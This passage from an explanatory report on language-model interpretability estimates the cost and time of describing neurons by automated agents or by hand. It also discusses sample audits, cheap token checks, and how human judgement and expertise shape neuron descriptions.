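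Having an agent run experiments costs even more. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $65 for MAIA, an agent running on GPT-4o, to describe 100 neurons in one image model and $116 for 100 in another. This includes second attempts at the 10 to 20 neurons in each model for which the first attempt produced no description. If an agent for language models cost the same per neuron, describing every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost between $300,000 and $530,000. The real price could be quite different, because text is cheaper to generate and process than images, but agents may also run for longer. It makes more sense to use agents only on neurons that matter for a particular question or whose descriptions score badly.

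Replacing a whole layer's activations with predictions from descriptions would be a much more demanding test of how much the descriptions explain. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 if a large language model made every prediction separately. Using a small model trained to make the predictions would cost much less, but researchers would have to repeat the test on many texts.

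Simple checks can reduce the work left for a language model. EleutherAI looks for features whose strongest 80% of activations fall on no more than 20 different tokens. It then puts each of those tokens among 19 random ones and measures how often the feature still activates. If the feature nearly always activates, the surrounding text hardly matters, and a list of tokens is a better description than a general statement about meaning. The check takes little compute, and it could also identify neurons like the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT.

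### Scaling up the manual method

At 3.6 minutes per neuron, one person could describe all 65,536 neurons of the 2021 model in about 3,900 hours, or a little over two working years. Geva and colleagues' students would probably have needed longer, because they also marked which patterns each prefix contained.

A team could read every neuron in a small model by hand. At the same pace, reading both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about 55,000 hours, or 31 working years. At $20 an hour, that would cost $1.1 million, around 50 times what Choi and colleagues spent. Having a second person read every neuron to measure agreement would double the cost.

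Auditing a sample is much more practical. About 385 random neurons are enough to estimate the share of wrong descriptions to within five percentage points, whether the model has 65,000 neurons or 65 million. Checking them at 3.6 minutes each takes 23 hours. A careful audit would take longer, because the auditor should also look at near misses. The audit would need a clear rule for what counts as wrong.

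### What people still do

People decide what the program looks for. Choi and colleagues chose chat logs and web pages because they were studying a chat model that had learned from web text, and they described only the strongest activations. They later found that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker ones. They could not have learned this from the scores, because the scoring texts came from the same range of activations.

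People also choose what counts as a strong activation. Suppose a neuron's maximum activation is 10, but it exceeds 5 on only one token in 10,000. If "strong" means more than half the maximum, the auditor reads only those rare tokens. If it means the top 1% of tokens, the auditor reads a hundred times as many, and most of them activate the neuron much more weakly. Cammarata thinks percentiles are popular because they are easier to think about, and is wary of using one standard for all neurons. Setting a separate standard may suit a close study of one neuron, but a fixed rule is easier for other researchers to check.

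Reading samples can reveal faults in the scores. OpenAI's 2023 study credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad. People and programs can also work together. The study credits Dan Mossing with finding neurons for similes, among others, by comparing GPT-4's descriptions with simple predictions based on tokens. A program can rank neurons by how badly the tokens alone explain them, and a person can then examine the highest-ranked ones.

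Some patterns are also hard to see without knowledge that isn't in the excerpts. Bricken and colleagues found three autoencoder features that respond to base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and by decoding other examples they found that it responds to base64 that contains ordinary text. An explainer given only the excerpts would have had three sets of similar-looking strings to work from, although an agent that could run a decoder might have found the rule.

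Cammarata's V-shaped image neuron shows how hard it is to estimate the time this kind of insight takes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that he recognised the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He had also co-written the 2020 paper that presented the same neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. An estimate of 3.6 minutes per neuron leaves out the years of experience behind a good description and the years an expert may spend without finding one.
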